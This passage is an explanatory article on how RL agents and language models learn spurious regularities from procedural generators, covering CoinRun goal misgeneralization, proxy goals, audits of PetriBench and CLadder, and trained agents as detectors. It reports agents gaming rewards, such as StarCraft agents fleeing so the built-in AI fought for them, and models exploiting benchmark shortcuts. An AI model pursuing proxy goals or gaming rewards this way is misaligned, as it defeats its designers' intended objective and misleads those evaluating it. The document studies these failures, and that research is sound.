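# Finding spurious regularities in level generators that no one thought to check

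## Level generators, rewards and spurious regularities

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every such problem to three signals between agent and environment: states (the information available to the agent), actions and rewards. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines formally as giving a probability to each possible action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, and the return is the total reward over that run.

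*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. A simple version of the maze is an empty five-by-five grid, where the mouse steps up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that quick agents do better than slow ones. With a factor of 0.9, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its fourth step has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73, while a mouse that takes eight steps has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48.

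A level is one complete arrangement of this little world, here a square for the mouse and a different square for the cheese. There are 25 × 24 = 600 such arrangements, and together they make up the level space. Nobody wants to draw levels by hand, so designers write a level generator, a program that turns a random number (the seed) into a level. Suppose the generator always puts the cheese in the top-left corner and varies only where the mouse starts. It can then produce 24 of the 600 levels, and those 24 are the generator's range. The level distribution says how often each level comes up. In symbols, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$ is

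$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ordinary training tries to make the average of this quantity over the level distribution as large as it can. The 576 levels outside the range have no influence on the result.

### CoinRun

Generated levels became popular because agents memorise levels. An agent with only ten to practise on can learn ten sequences of button presses and nothing else. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built to measure how many levels an agent must see before it copes with new ones. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them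 moving, and hitting any of them is fatal. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

A seed fully determines each CoinRun level, and the game accepts 2³² seeds. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another on a new level every episode, about two million in all. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. This design became standard. In the usual protocol for Procgen, a later suite of generated games that includes CoinRun, an agent trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full distribution (*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

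In all these tests, the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, which is the right choice for measuring memorisation. It also meant that every CoinRun test level had its coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that looked for the coin would have scored much the same as one that just ran right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random reachable spots. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. They sometimes collected it in passing; the ordinary agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, did so 55.5% of the time.

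The obvious remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training a series of agents that differed only in how often the coin's position was random. Surprisingly, randomizing it in only 2% of training levels made agents run past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the rate further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind then repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using a different training algorithm and an agent with a memory. They drew the coin's horizontal position from a band ending at the right-hand edge of the level and varied the band's width, whereas the earlier team had varied how often the coin moved. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. Frequent small displacements therefore broke the habit, as rare displacements of any size had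 in the earlier experiment. Shah and colleagues averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The 2% doesn't necessarily apply to other games. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese always sat in the upper right corner, then let its position vary within a region around that corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance with cheese in random places improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Neither team offers a rule for predicting how much variation a given game needs.

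### Spurious regularities and proxy goals

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it comes from chance or from a third thing that causes both, rather than from one causing the other. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 machine learning papers on spurious correlations for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that very few relied on causal definitions. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held up on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether relying on it did social harm.

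In a level generator, a spurious regularity is a pattern in the generated levels that predicts reward, or the right action, but is not part of the intended task. Nobody can tell from the levels alone whether a pattern is spurious, because that depends on the intended task. Cobbe and colleagues described the aim of their game as "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Read literally, that makes the right-hand end part of the task, and an agent that runs there has done nothing wrong. The coin's position became a spurious regularity once somebody wanted an agent that would fetch coins from anywhere. Designers can also make a correlation part of the task. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) uses small grid mazes in which moss and lava tiles correlate with the position of the goal. The designers wanted the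 agent to exploit the tiles, and they counted levels with the correlation reversed as a different task.

An agent may learn a proxy goal from such a pattern, meaning a goal that earns nearly the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" on the five-by-five grid. In all 24 levels the generator can produce, the two goals require the same moves. Of the other 576 levels, 12 have the cheese on the only shortest path to the corner. In the remaining 564, a mouse that takes a shortest path to the corner and stays there can miss the cheese. Levels like these, where pursuing the proxy loses reward under the intended goal, are called distinguishing levels.

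Training may leave the proxy in place even when the generator produces a few distinguishing levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then it may accept the proxy policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) covers the extreme case, where the training environment is wholly ambiguous between two goals that diverge badly elsewhere. It proves that a training method with no preference among equally capable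 agents may return one that pursues the wrong goal.

These theorems establish what training can produce, but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, agents did learn the proxy when no training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. Making 2% of the levels distinguish the two was enough to remove most of the proxy-following behaviour, even though an agent following the proxy would have lost at most 2% of the available reward.

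### Goal misgeneralization and lost competence

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the term with the coin experiment, which has become the standard example.

An agent can also fail in new situations by losing its skill. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this for CoinRun in their conference talk by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When its view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. Both kinds of failure produce a low score, but only goal misgeneralization indicates that training left the goal ambiguous. Goal misgeneralization can also do more damage, because the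 agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization is hard to distinguish formally from other failures. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it comes from something trying to reach a goal (the "agent" explanation), or from a fixed set of reactions (the "device" explanation). They define goal misgeneralization as low reward together with a path that is more probable under the agent explanation. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with paths constructed to imitate each kind of behaviour. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it struck a memorised route got 0.0674. The method sorted these cases correctly, but they had built the paths to be clear cases, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large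 environments.

Their definition also leaves "low reward" undefined, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would let it achieve that goal. This excludes agents that pursue the wrong goal because they can no longer achieve the right one. Friedl and colleagues give the most exact definition. It requires the agent to be optimal for the intended goal in training and, in the new situations, optimal for some other goal while doing very badly on the intended one. No real network is optimal in this sense, and they don't quantify "very badly". In practice, people still decide by watching what the agent does.

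### Knowing where to look

The coin experiment worked because the experimenters already knew the pattern. They had chosen to keep the coin at the right-hand end, so they knew which feature to change in the test and could see at once what the agent was doing instead of pursuing the coin. Their other demonstrations also began with a known pattern. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward, they trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

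The experimenters had put the coin beside the end wall in every CoinRun level, but they still had to test what the agent had learned from this. The agent ran to the end of the level, which was consistent with both "move right" and "get to the end wall". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it and kept going in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Yet the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent had learned two different proxies from the same regularity.

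Predicting which proxy an agent will adopt is not much easier. In one maze, an agent that had learned to fetch a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a far larger experiment of this type, with 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects. The preferences were coherent, in that a single score per object predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. But in these mazes, agents tended to favour shape over colour.

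The agent that had to visit coloured spheres is closer to the case of someone who has a generator but doesn't suspect any particular regularity. In training it sometimes had a partner, a scripted bot that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. Nobody had set this up as a trap. The habit came to light when the agent was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties that it could observe. Somebody still had to think of building that bot. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they acknowledge that a designer would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. A generator may contain regularities that nobody has thought to vary or test. Moving the coin exposed one regularity, but only because someone had thought of the coin, which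 leaves open how to find the others.

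## What makes a regularity unnamed, and why audits miss it

The usual way to look for spurious regularities is to write down the features that might give the answer away and test each one. Call this a named-feature audit. It needs a finite list of functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$, each of which turns a level $\theta$ into a number or a yes/no value, and a target $y(\theta)$, which is either the reward or the correct action. The auditor draws many levels from the generator, computes the functions and the target for each, and flags $f_i$ if

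$$\operatorname{assoc}\big(f_i(\theta),\,y(\theta)\big)>\tau,$$

where assoc measures association (the size of a correlation, for instance) and the threshold $\tau$ leaves room for chance.

A sensible list of features can miss the fault even on the five-by-five grid with the cheese always in the top-left corner. Suppose the auditor lists the row and column of the mouse and of the cheese, and tests each for correlation with the correct first move. The audit flags the mouse's row, because a mouse in the top row has to go left, but that is part of the task. It doesn't flag the cheese's column, because a quantity that never varies can't correlate with anything. To catch the fault, the list would need a function that relates the correct move to the direction of the corner, or the auditor would have to check separately for features that stay constant. Shah and colleagues point out that many features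 stay fixed throughout any training run, and they leave it to future work to estimate what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralization when they change.

A spurious regularity is unnamed if no function on the auditor's list captures it, so the audit would miss it however many levels the auditor drew. If door colour is on the list but hasn't been tested, it isn't unnamed, because the auditor can still run the test to find out how well it predicts reward. An unnamed regularity doesn't have to affect any agent, and auditing the levels won't reveal whether a particular agent has learned it.

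### Longer lists

An audit with a longer list of properties can still miss a regularity that depends on a combination of them. Suppose an auditor has 20 yes/no properties of a maze, including whether the door is red and whether the floor has tiles, and the cheese is on the left exactly when one of these two is true and the other is false. If red doors and tiled floors each appear independently in half the levels, neither property alone predicts where the cheese is, but the two together determine it. An audit that tests one property at a time will pass this generator even though both properties are on the list.

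So the auditor has to test combinations. Twenty true-or-false properties form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 760 two-property patterns. There are 1,140 triples with eight combinations each, which makes 9,120 three-property patterns. If a pattern can involve any number of the properties, with each one required to be true, required to be false or ignored, there are $3^{20}-1$ patterns, about 3.5 billion.

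False alarms increase with the number of patterns tested. At the conventional 5% threshold, a generator with no real patterns would still produce about 38 false alarms among the 760 patterns tested and 456 among the 9,120. This part of the problem is manageable because an auditor with a generator can always make more levels. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm among 9,120 tests to 5% requires a threshold of about 0.0000055 per test, and the auditor then needs roughly four times as many levels to have the same chance of detecting a given pattern.

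Extra levels don't filter out associations that are real but come from the task itself. Distance to the cheese predicts the return in any maze, and so do many combinations that include distance. Somebody has to judge whether each flagged association is spurious, which is feasible for dozens of flags but not for thousands.

An auditor can avoid enumerating the combinations by training a classifier, a program that predicts the target from all the listed features at once. Some classifiers find combinations by themselves, but only combinations of the listed features, so none of the 3.5 billion patterns includes a property missing from the original 20.

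If the classifier is given the whole level instead of the list, its success is no evidence of a shortcut. The correct action follows from the whole level, so a powerful enough classifier would predict it by solving the task. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, rely on this point when they audit test questions for language models. They use classifiers too simple to have the ability under test, so any success must come from surface cues. An audit of this type therefore has to restrict what the classifier sees or how powerful it is, and somebody has to choose the restriction.

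### Plots of metrics that designers choose

Game designers commonly inspect a level generator with expressive range analysis, a standard method that Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced in 2010. The designer generates a large set of levels, computes two metrics for each, and plots the levels as a heatmap with one metric on each axis. Dense patches show what the generator usually produces, and empty regions show what it rarely or never produces. Smith and Whitehead used linearity, which measures how flat a level is, and leniency, which roughly measures how easy it is.

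A designer can see only the kinds of sameness that the chosen metrics measure. Withington and Tokarchuk (2023) write in *The Right Variety* that researchers usually reuse a pair of metrics from earlier work without justifying it, follow their intuition, or plot every pair they can think of. With $n$ metrics there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and Withington and Tokarchuk had more than 150 to rank for Super Mario levels alone. They also note that a plot can show great variety on two metrics while hiding that all the levels are alike on a third. CoinRun's levels, for example, could have varied widely in linearity and leniency even with every coin at the right-hand end.

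Researchers still borrow metrics. In *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2025) used definitions from previous work to plot Super Mario segments by density (the number of tiles that aren't background) and difficulty (the number of tiles with enemies or hazards). They then made their generator fill in the sparse regions of the plot. This is a good way to get more variety in density and difficulty, but it gives no assurance about anything else. Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that such evaluations can depend on the metrics.

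In *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings*, Withington and Tokarchuk (2022) tried to get past the limit of two metrics. They trained a neural network to predict four metrics from a level's layout, then plotted levels by the network's internal representation, compressed to two dimensions. Someone still had to name the four metrics. For comparison, they also compressed the raw layouts without using any metrics. But that compression keeps the directions in which levels differ most, so a feature that is the same in every level has no effect on the plot.

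Expressive range analysis is also weaker than a full named-feature audit because it doesn't plot reward. It can show that a generator lacks variety, but not that some feature predicts the right action.

### A careful audit: PetriBench

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger et al., 2026) reports an audit that does include the answers. Its generator produces puzzles for language models rather than levels for a game-playing agent, but in both cases a solver might learn regularities introduced by the generator. The puzzles are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A typical question is whether the net can reach a deadlock, a state in which no move is possible.

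Before testing anything, Koussios and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers and shuffled the labels of the places and moves to remove any trace of the order of construction. Then they listed simple statistics that can be read directly off the net, including the number of places, moves, connections and tokens, the number of places that start empty, and the largest and smallest starting token counts. For each of six question types, they fitted a linear model to predict the answer from these statistics and scored it on held-out questions.

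The models did almost no better than trivial guessing. They ranged from 4.83 percentage points worse, on deadlock questions, to 4.00 points better, on whether a given move can ever happen. Each yes/no type had 600 questions, so chance alone would routinely shift a score by about two points. The largest deviation was also a loss, so the 4-point gain is at best weak evidence of a shortcut.

The PetriBench paper draws a suitably narrow conclusion, that the answers can't be recovered from basic size and token statistics alone. It also concedes that any procedural generator "necessarily induces a particular distribution over instances", which a solver could in principle exploit. The generator fixes most answers by construction. It builds some nets around shared resources that can run out and others around loops that can run forever, then surrounds these with distracting structure. A recognisable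 fragment left over from the construction could reveal the answer without changing any of the totals the audit checked. The audit's linear model also adds up separate contributions, so even among the statistics it was given, it would miss a pattern that depends on a combination of features, such as a red door with a tiled floor. PetriBench may well contain no such shortcut, but this audit couldn't have found one.

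### CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates yes/no questions to test whether language models can reason about cause and effect. Each question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks something like whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. Suppose 60% of people who take a pill recover, compared with 30% of those who don't. This doesn't show that the pill works, because healthier people may be more likely to take it. To answer properly, a model has to use the description of what influences what.

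Two checks suggested that CLadder's questions were sound. Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words, in case models were relying on everyday associations, and saw essentially no change in performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues then included CLadder in a survey of 19 sets of test questions. They trained classifiers on single words, adjacent pairs of words and measures such as readability, and found that these features predicted the answers detectably better than chance in 9 of the 19 sets. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLadder was among the sets least exposed to this problem. By then more than 380 papers had cited CLadder, and more than 20 other evaluations had used its data.

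Clarke and colleagues found that two numbers are almost enough to answer some types of question. When a question asks about the average effect of a treatment, the first two probabilities are often the outcome rates without and with the treatment. Comparing them, and noting whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, gives the right answer almost every time, even though some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities. The same method works for questions about the effect on people who actually received the treatment.

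They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on about 40 superficial features of the text. It answered 87% of new questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.4% on the same generated questions without extended reasoning and 93.5% with it. The forest scored 100% on questions about collider bias (a misleading correlation between two independent causes that appears when someone looks only at cases selected by their shared effect) because the generator's code sets the answer from the wording alone. The answer to "does X affect Y" is always no and the answer to "does X not affect Y" is always yes, regardless of the number shown in the question.

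A predictable answer doesn't prove that language models use the shortcut, so Clarke and colleagues also removed text that a proper solution needs. Removing the background conditions, the description of what influences what, or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

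These deletions are good evidence that the models can do without the causal description, but they are less informative about what the models use instead. A model might compare the two probabilities, or it might fill in the missing causes from its general knowledge of the story. Clarke and colleagues think it most likely that the models learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. In support, they show that four smaller models rose from between 52% and 64% to above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions. But on CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions, the random forest still scored 79.1% while every frontier model they tried scored about 50%, so the frontier models apparently don't rely on the same combination of features as the forest.

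### What list would have caught it?

In hindsight, the list needs only two functions, one for whether the first probability is larger than the second and one for whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Both are ordinary, and both are among Clarke and colleagues' 40 features.

After listing the features, the auditor would still have to test combinations of them. If the generator uses the two wordings equally often and puts the larger number first half the time, neither feature predicts the answer without the other, as with the red door and the tiled floor. Preferably, the auditor would also test each question type separately, since the rule holds for some types and not others.

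This also explains why the two earlier checks missed it. Swapping in nonsense words changed the nouns but not the numbers or phrasing. The survey's classifiers summed weighted word counts, so they could not compare two numbers in the text or reverse the comparison when the wording changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that their cues were relatively narrow and far from comprehensive. Both checks were reasonable, but a clean result showed only that the features they covered were clean.

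Clarke and colleagues' longer list has the same limitation. On one type of question, deterministic counterfactuals (what would have happened in a system with no randomness), their forest scored 48.6%, no better than a coin toss. That score could mean that those questions contain no shortcut, or that they contain one that isn't among the 40 features.

Clarke and colleagues also tried features that nobody had named, using BERT, an older language model, to convert each question into a list of numbers. A forest trained on these reached 76.2%, well above chance but below the hand-written list. An auditor who knew nothing about CLadder's patterns could therefore have learned that something was wrong, but not what. The method still relied on some human insight, because BERT's numbers didn't represent the probabilities in the questions, so Clarke and colleagues added those separately.

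Reading the generator's code finally explained many of the patterns. Besides the collider rule, Clarke and colleagues found that one version of CLadder gives its causal effects consistent directions across all 37 of its ordinary stories, so recognising the story is often enough to answer the question. Reading the code requires no list, and it may be the best audit available for a generator of modest size, but the reader must be able to see what follows from the code. The collider rule is a single formula, whereas the comparison of two probabilities follows from how the generator samples its numbers and isn't written in any line of code. Clarke and colleagues describe other patterns in the data as far harder to spot by inspection.

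### How known cases came to light

The agent described earlier, which learned to follow its partner, shows how a careful test can have the same blind spot as the generator. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team built that agent for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Its generator varied the terrain, the obstacles, the positions of the spheres and the order in which the agent had to visit them. With five spheres, an agent that picked an order at random had a one-in-twelve chance of being right. The program gave the scripted partner the correct order, so the agent did better by following it.

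The team also tested the agent during training on tasks outside the training set, which they hand-picked to represent a wide range of worlds, games and partners. Some worlds were empty and others were full of obstacles. The partner in each task was a recording of a team member playing it, so the agent had to follow human movement instead of a bot's. But the human player also knew the correct order. The tests never included a partner who was wrong, so an agent that followed any partner in any world would have passed them.

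The flaw appeared only with a partner that got the order wrong. Shah and colleagues, who made the case known as an example of goal misgeneralization, class it as found "in the wild", unlike the examples they designed for the purpose. They thank a colleague, Ed Hughes, for alerting them to it. They had not searched for it with a method that others could apply to a different generator.

Other discoveries were just as informal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, most of them first-hand, of AI systems that surprised their makers. Most concern faulty rewards or simulators rather than patterns in generated levels, but they show how researchers notice that an agent has learned the wrong thing. Jakob Foerster recalls training teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought all was well until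 they looked at the behaviour. The agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

In another account, an agent playing Pokémon earned reward for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. It left the first room quickly and then stopped exploring. Its designer studied the spot where it was stuck and found animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. The Pokémon agent visibly stalled, while the StarCraft agents' scores showed no sign of trouble, but in both cases somebody worked out the cause by watching the agent, without a list of suspect features.

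Dharna and colleagues selected their accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such faults occur or what share of them researchers notice. It probably over-represents behaviour that looks strange on screen and under-represents faults like the CoinRun agent's running right, which looked normal while the coin was at the right end of the level.

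## The argument for using a trained agent as the detector

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not anyone has listed the pattern behind it. The agent that learned to follow its partner had picked up a pattern that its designers' own tests missed. Methods that use a trained agent as a detector try to make such discoveries on purpose: train an agent on the generator in the usual way, then find out what it has come to rely on. For this to expose an unnamed regularity, and for a clean result to mean anything, five premises have to hold:

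1. Training makes the agent rely on the regularity.
2. Somebody can produce levels in which the regularity breaks.
3. Somebody can recognise the resulting failure.
4. Somebody can trace the failure to its cause and state that cause.
5. When the search stops finding failures, little remains to be found.

The first four premises describe steps in finding a single regularity, and losses compound across the steps. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the procedure would find only 41% of the regularities. Premise 5 is about what a clean result means, which matters most to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent. A method could find dozens of regularities and still give no assurance about the rest. This section defines what it means for a level to break a regularity, then tests premise 1. Later sections take up premises 2 to 5.

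### Distinguishing levels, defined

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two goals on a single level $\theta$, the intended goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde R$. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

It is $C$-distinguishing, for some constant $C\ge 0$, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

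$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta).$$

One such policy is enough, so a distinguishing level doesn't guarantee a failure. On the five-by-five grid, for example, the mouse could start diagonally next to the top-left corner, with the cheese directly above the mouse. If a corner-seeking mouse can walk over the cheese without stopping, it has two shortest routes to the corner. It gets the cheese by accident if it goes up first and misses it if it goes left first, so a tester who runs this level once might see nothing wrong.

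$\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels in training, weighted by how often each level comes up, and $\beta$ is the same share in deployment. The cheese is always in the top-left corner in training, so $\alpha=0$. Of all 600 levels, 564 are distinguishing for any $C$ up to 0.4, because even the longest trip to the cheese earns the mouse 0.48. If deployment draws evenly from all 600, $\beta=564/600=0.94$.

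These definitions apply even if nobody knows the proxy goal in advance, so they cover regularities that no one has named. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can run distinguishing levels before deployment and that the reward is trustworthy on those levels. These assumptions roughly match premises 2 and 3.

### Why training reward cannot identify the goal

Two mice trained on the generator with the fixed cheese could learn different goals, one to go to the cheese and the other to go to the corner. Both goals require the same moves in all 24 training levels, so every average over those levels is the same for both mice.

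More episodes don't help. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that the cheese is twice as likely as the corner to be what a mouse has learned. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the training data are

$$\frac{P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{corner}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{cheese})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{corner})}\times\frac{2}{1}=1\times 2.$$

After a million episodes, the odds between a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse are still two to one. Test levels from the same generator don't change those odds. But when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner and the mouse starts in the centre, a cheese-seeking mouse earns 0.73 and a corner-seeking mouse earns nothing.

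That one level distinguishes only between these two goals. A mouse that had learned "go to whichever corner has something in it" would also earn 0.73, and catching it would take a level with the cheese away from the corners. Each alternative goal requires a level that distinguishes it from the intended one, and when no one has identified the regularities, no one has a list of the alternative goals.

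The same problem arises when a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude that, without further assumptions, scores on data from the training source can't be used to choose the model that will do best on data from other sources.

If the reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, which one the agent learns depends on what is easy to learn with that network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or yields reward more often along the way. Compared with "find the coin", "move right" plausibly meets both conditions. This is a reason to expect premise 1 to hold fairly often, but it doesn't show that an agent will learn every regularity its generator contains.

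### Planted cues that agents learned and ignored

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested premise 1 by planting cues. They used reinforcement learning to train language models that can call tools. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions, which a web search helps answer, and half were mathematics problems, which running Python code helps solve. In one group of experiments, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web-index number. They then attached the tag to school mathematics problems, for which searching the web is pointless. The agents trained with the web-index tag searched on 40.1% of the tagged problems and on 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

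The reverse experiment mostly failed. In training, every mathematics problem carried a tag that suggested programming, and these tags predicted the useful tool just as well. Yet when Yang and colleagues moved the tags to factual questions, no tag raised Python use by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond its effect on agents that had never trained with that tag.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to skill. Training raised accuracy on the factual questions from about 45% to 75%, but accuracy in mathematics stayed at 45% to 50%, so the agents had no reliable use of Python that they could associate with a tag. The tag's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The agents learned only one of the two tasks, so the link with skill rests on a single comparison. But that link fits an earlier suggestion by Langosco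 and colleagues that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal only if its training was varied enough to give it robust skills.

A weak or half-trained agent is therefore a poor detector. It may pass every test because it hasn't learned enough to exploit the regularity, while a better agent trained on the same generator may exploit it. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the habit. On the school problems, agents trained with the web-index tag got 83.0% right when the tag was present and 84.4% when it was absent, since a pointless search rarely makes the answer wrong.

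An agent can also change which cues it relies on during training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that image classifiers tend to adopt a texture cue that predicts the label well early in training. Weakening the cue in that period reduces or delays the shortcut, but later training on images where the cue is reliable again can quickly bring the shortcut back. If an agent is checked halfway through training, the results may be out of date by the end.

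However, an agent can also learn a spurious pattern that the generator never contained, because its own behaviour produces one. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. Suppose a signal at the start of a corridor tells a mouse which way to turn at the far end, and the mouse gets into the habit of walking along the left wall after one signal and the right wall after the other. It can then forget the signal and turn according to the wall it is next to. If it slides across the corridor on ice, it turns the wrong way. Nothing in the levels links the walls to the correct turn, so a designer who looked for the cause in the generator would find no fault there.

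### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it seemed to have learned the colour of its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) checked this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and running over ten million test episodes.

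Ramanauskas and Şimşek first had to fix a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then trained 100 agents in a simpler maze without this flaw. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

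A general preference for colour over shape can't explain that. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can find a yellow line from either grid alone, and one that uses the green grid will treat a green line much like the original goal. Which grid an agent used varied with the seed. On plain black backgrounds, roughly as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, and many had no strong preference. The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

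A designer listing possible cues for this maze would surely include colour and shape, but probably not "brightness in the green channel". So agents do pick up cues that a sensible list would omit. Identifying this one took hundreds of agents and several redesigned tests, which is less encouraging for premise 4.

Brown and Young give a more systematic picture of which cues win. Their agents learned to reach one object, or two different objects in successive stages of training, with goals in three colours and four shapes. The test pairs also included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared as goals, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair. The single score per object mentioned earlier, $s$, gives the probability that an agent chooses $A$ over $B$:

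$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-back pairs. That figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with decoy objects.

The accuracy is encouraging for premise 1 because it means that a preference an agent showed in one test on unfamiliar levels tended to show up in others. However, the scores come from watching the same agent make other choices. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history, with some success, but it starts from a list of the colours and shapes involved, so it can't anticipate a cue that isn't on the list.

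Some features also influenced the agents' preferences much more than others. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained to reach a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Redness predicted reward perfectly in both cases, but it became the main cue only when the shape was a weak one.

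### How one cue hides another

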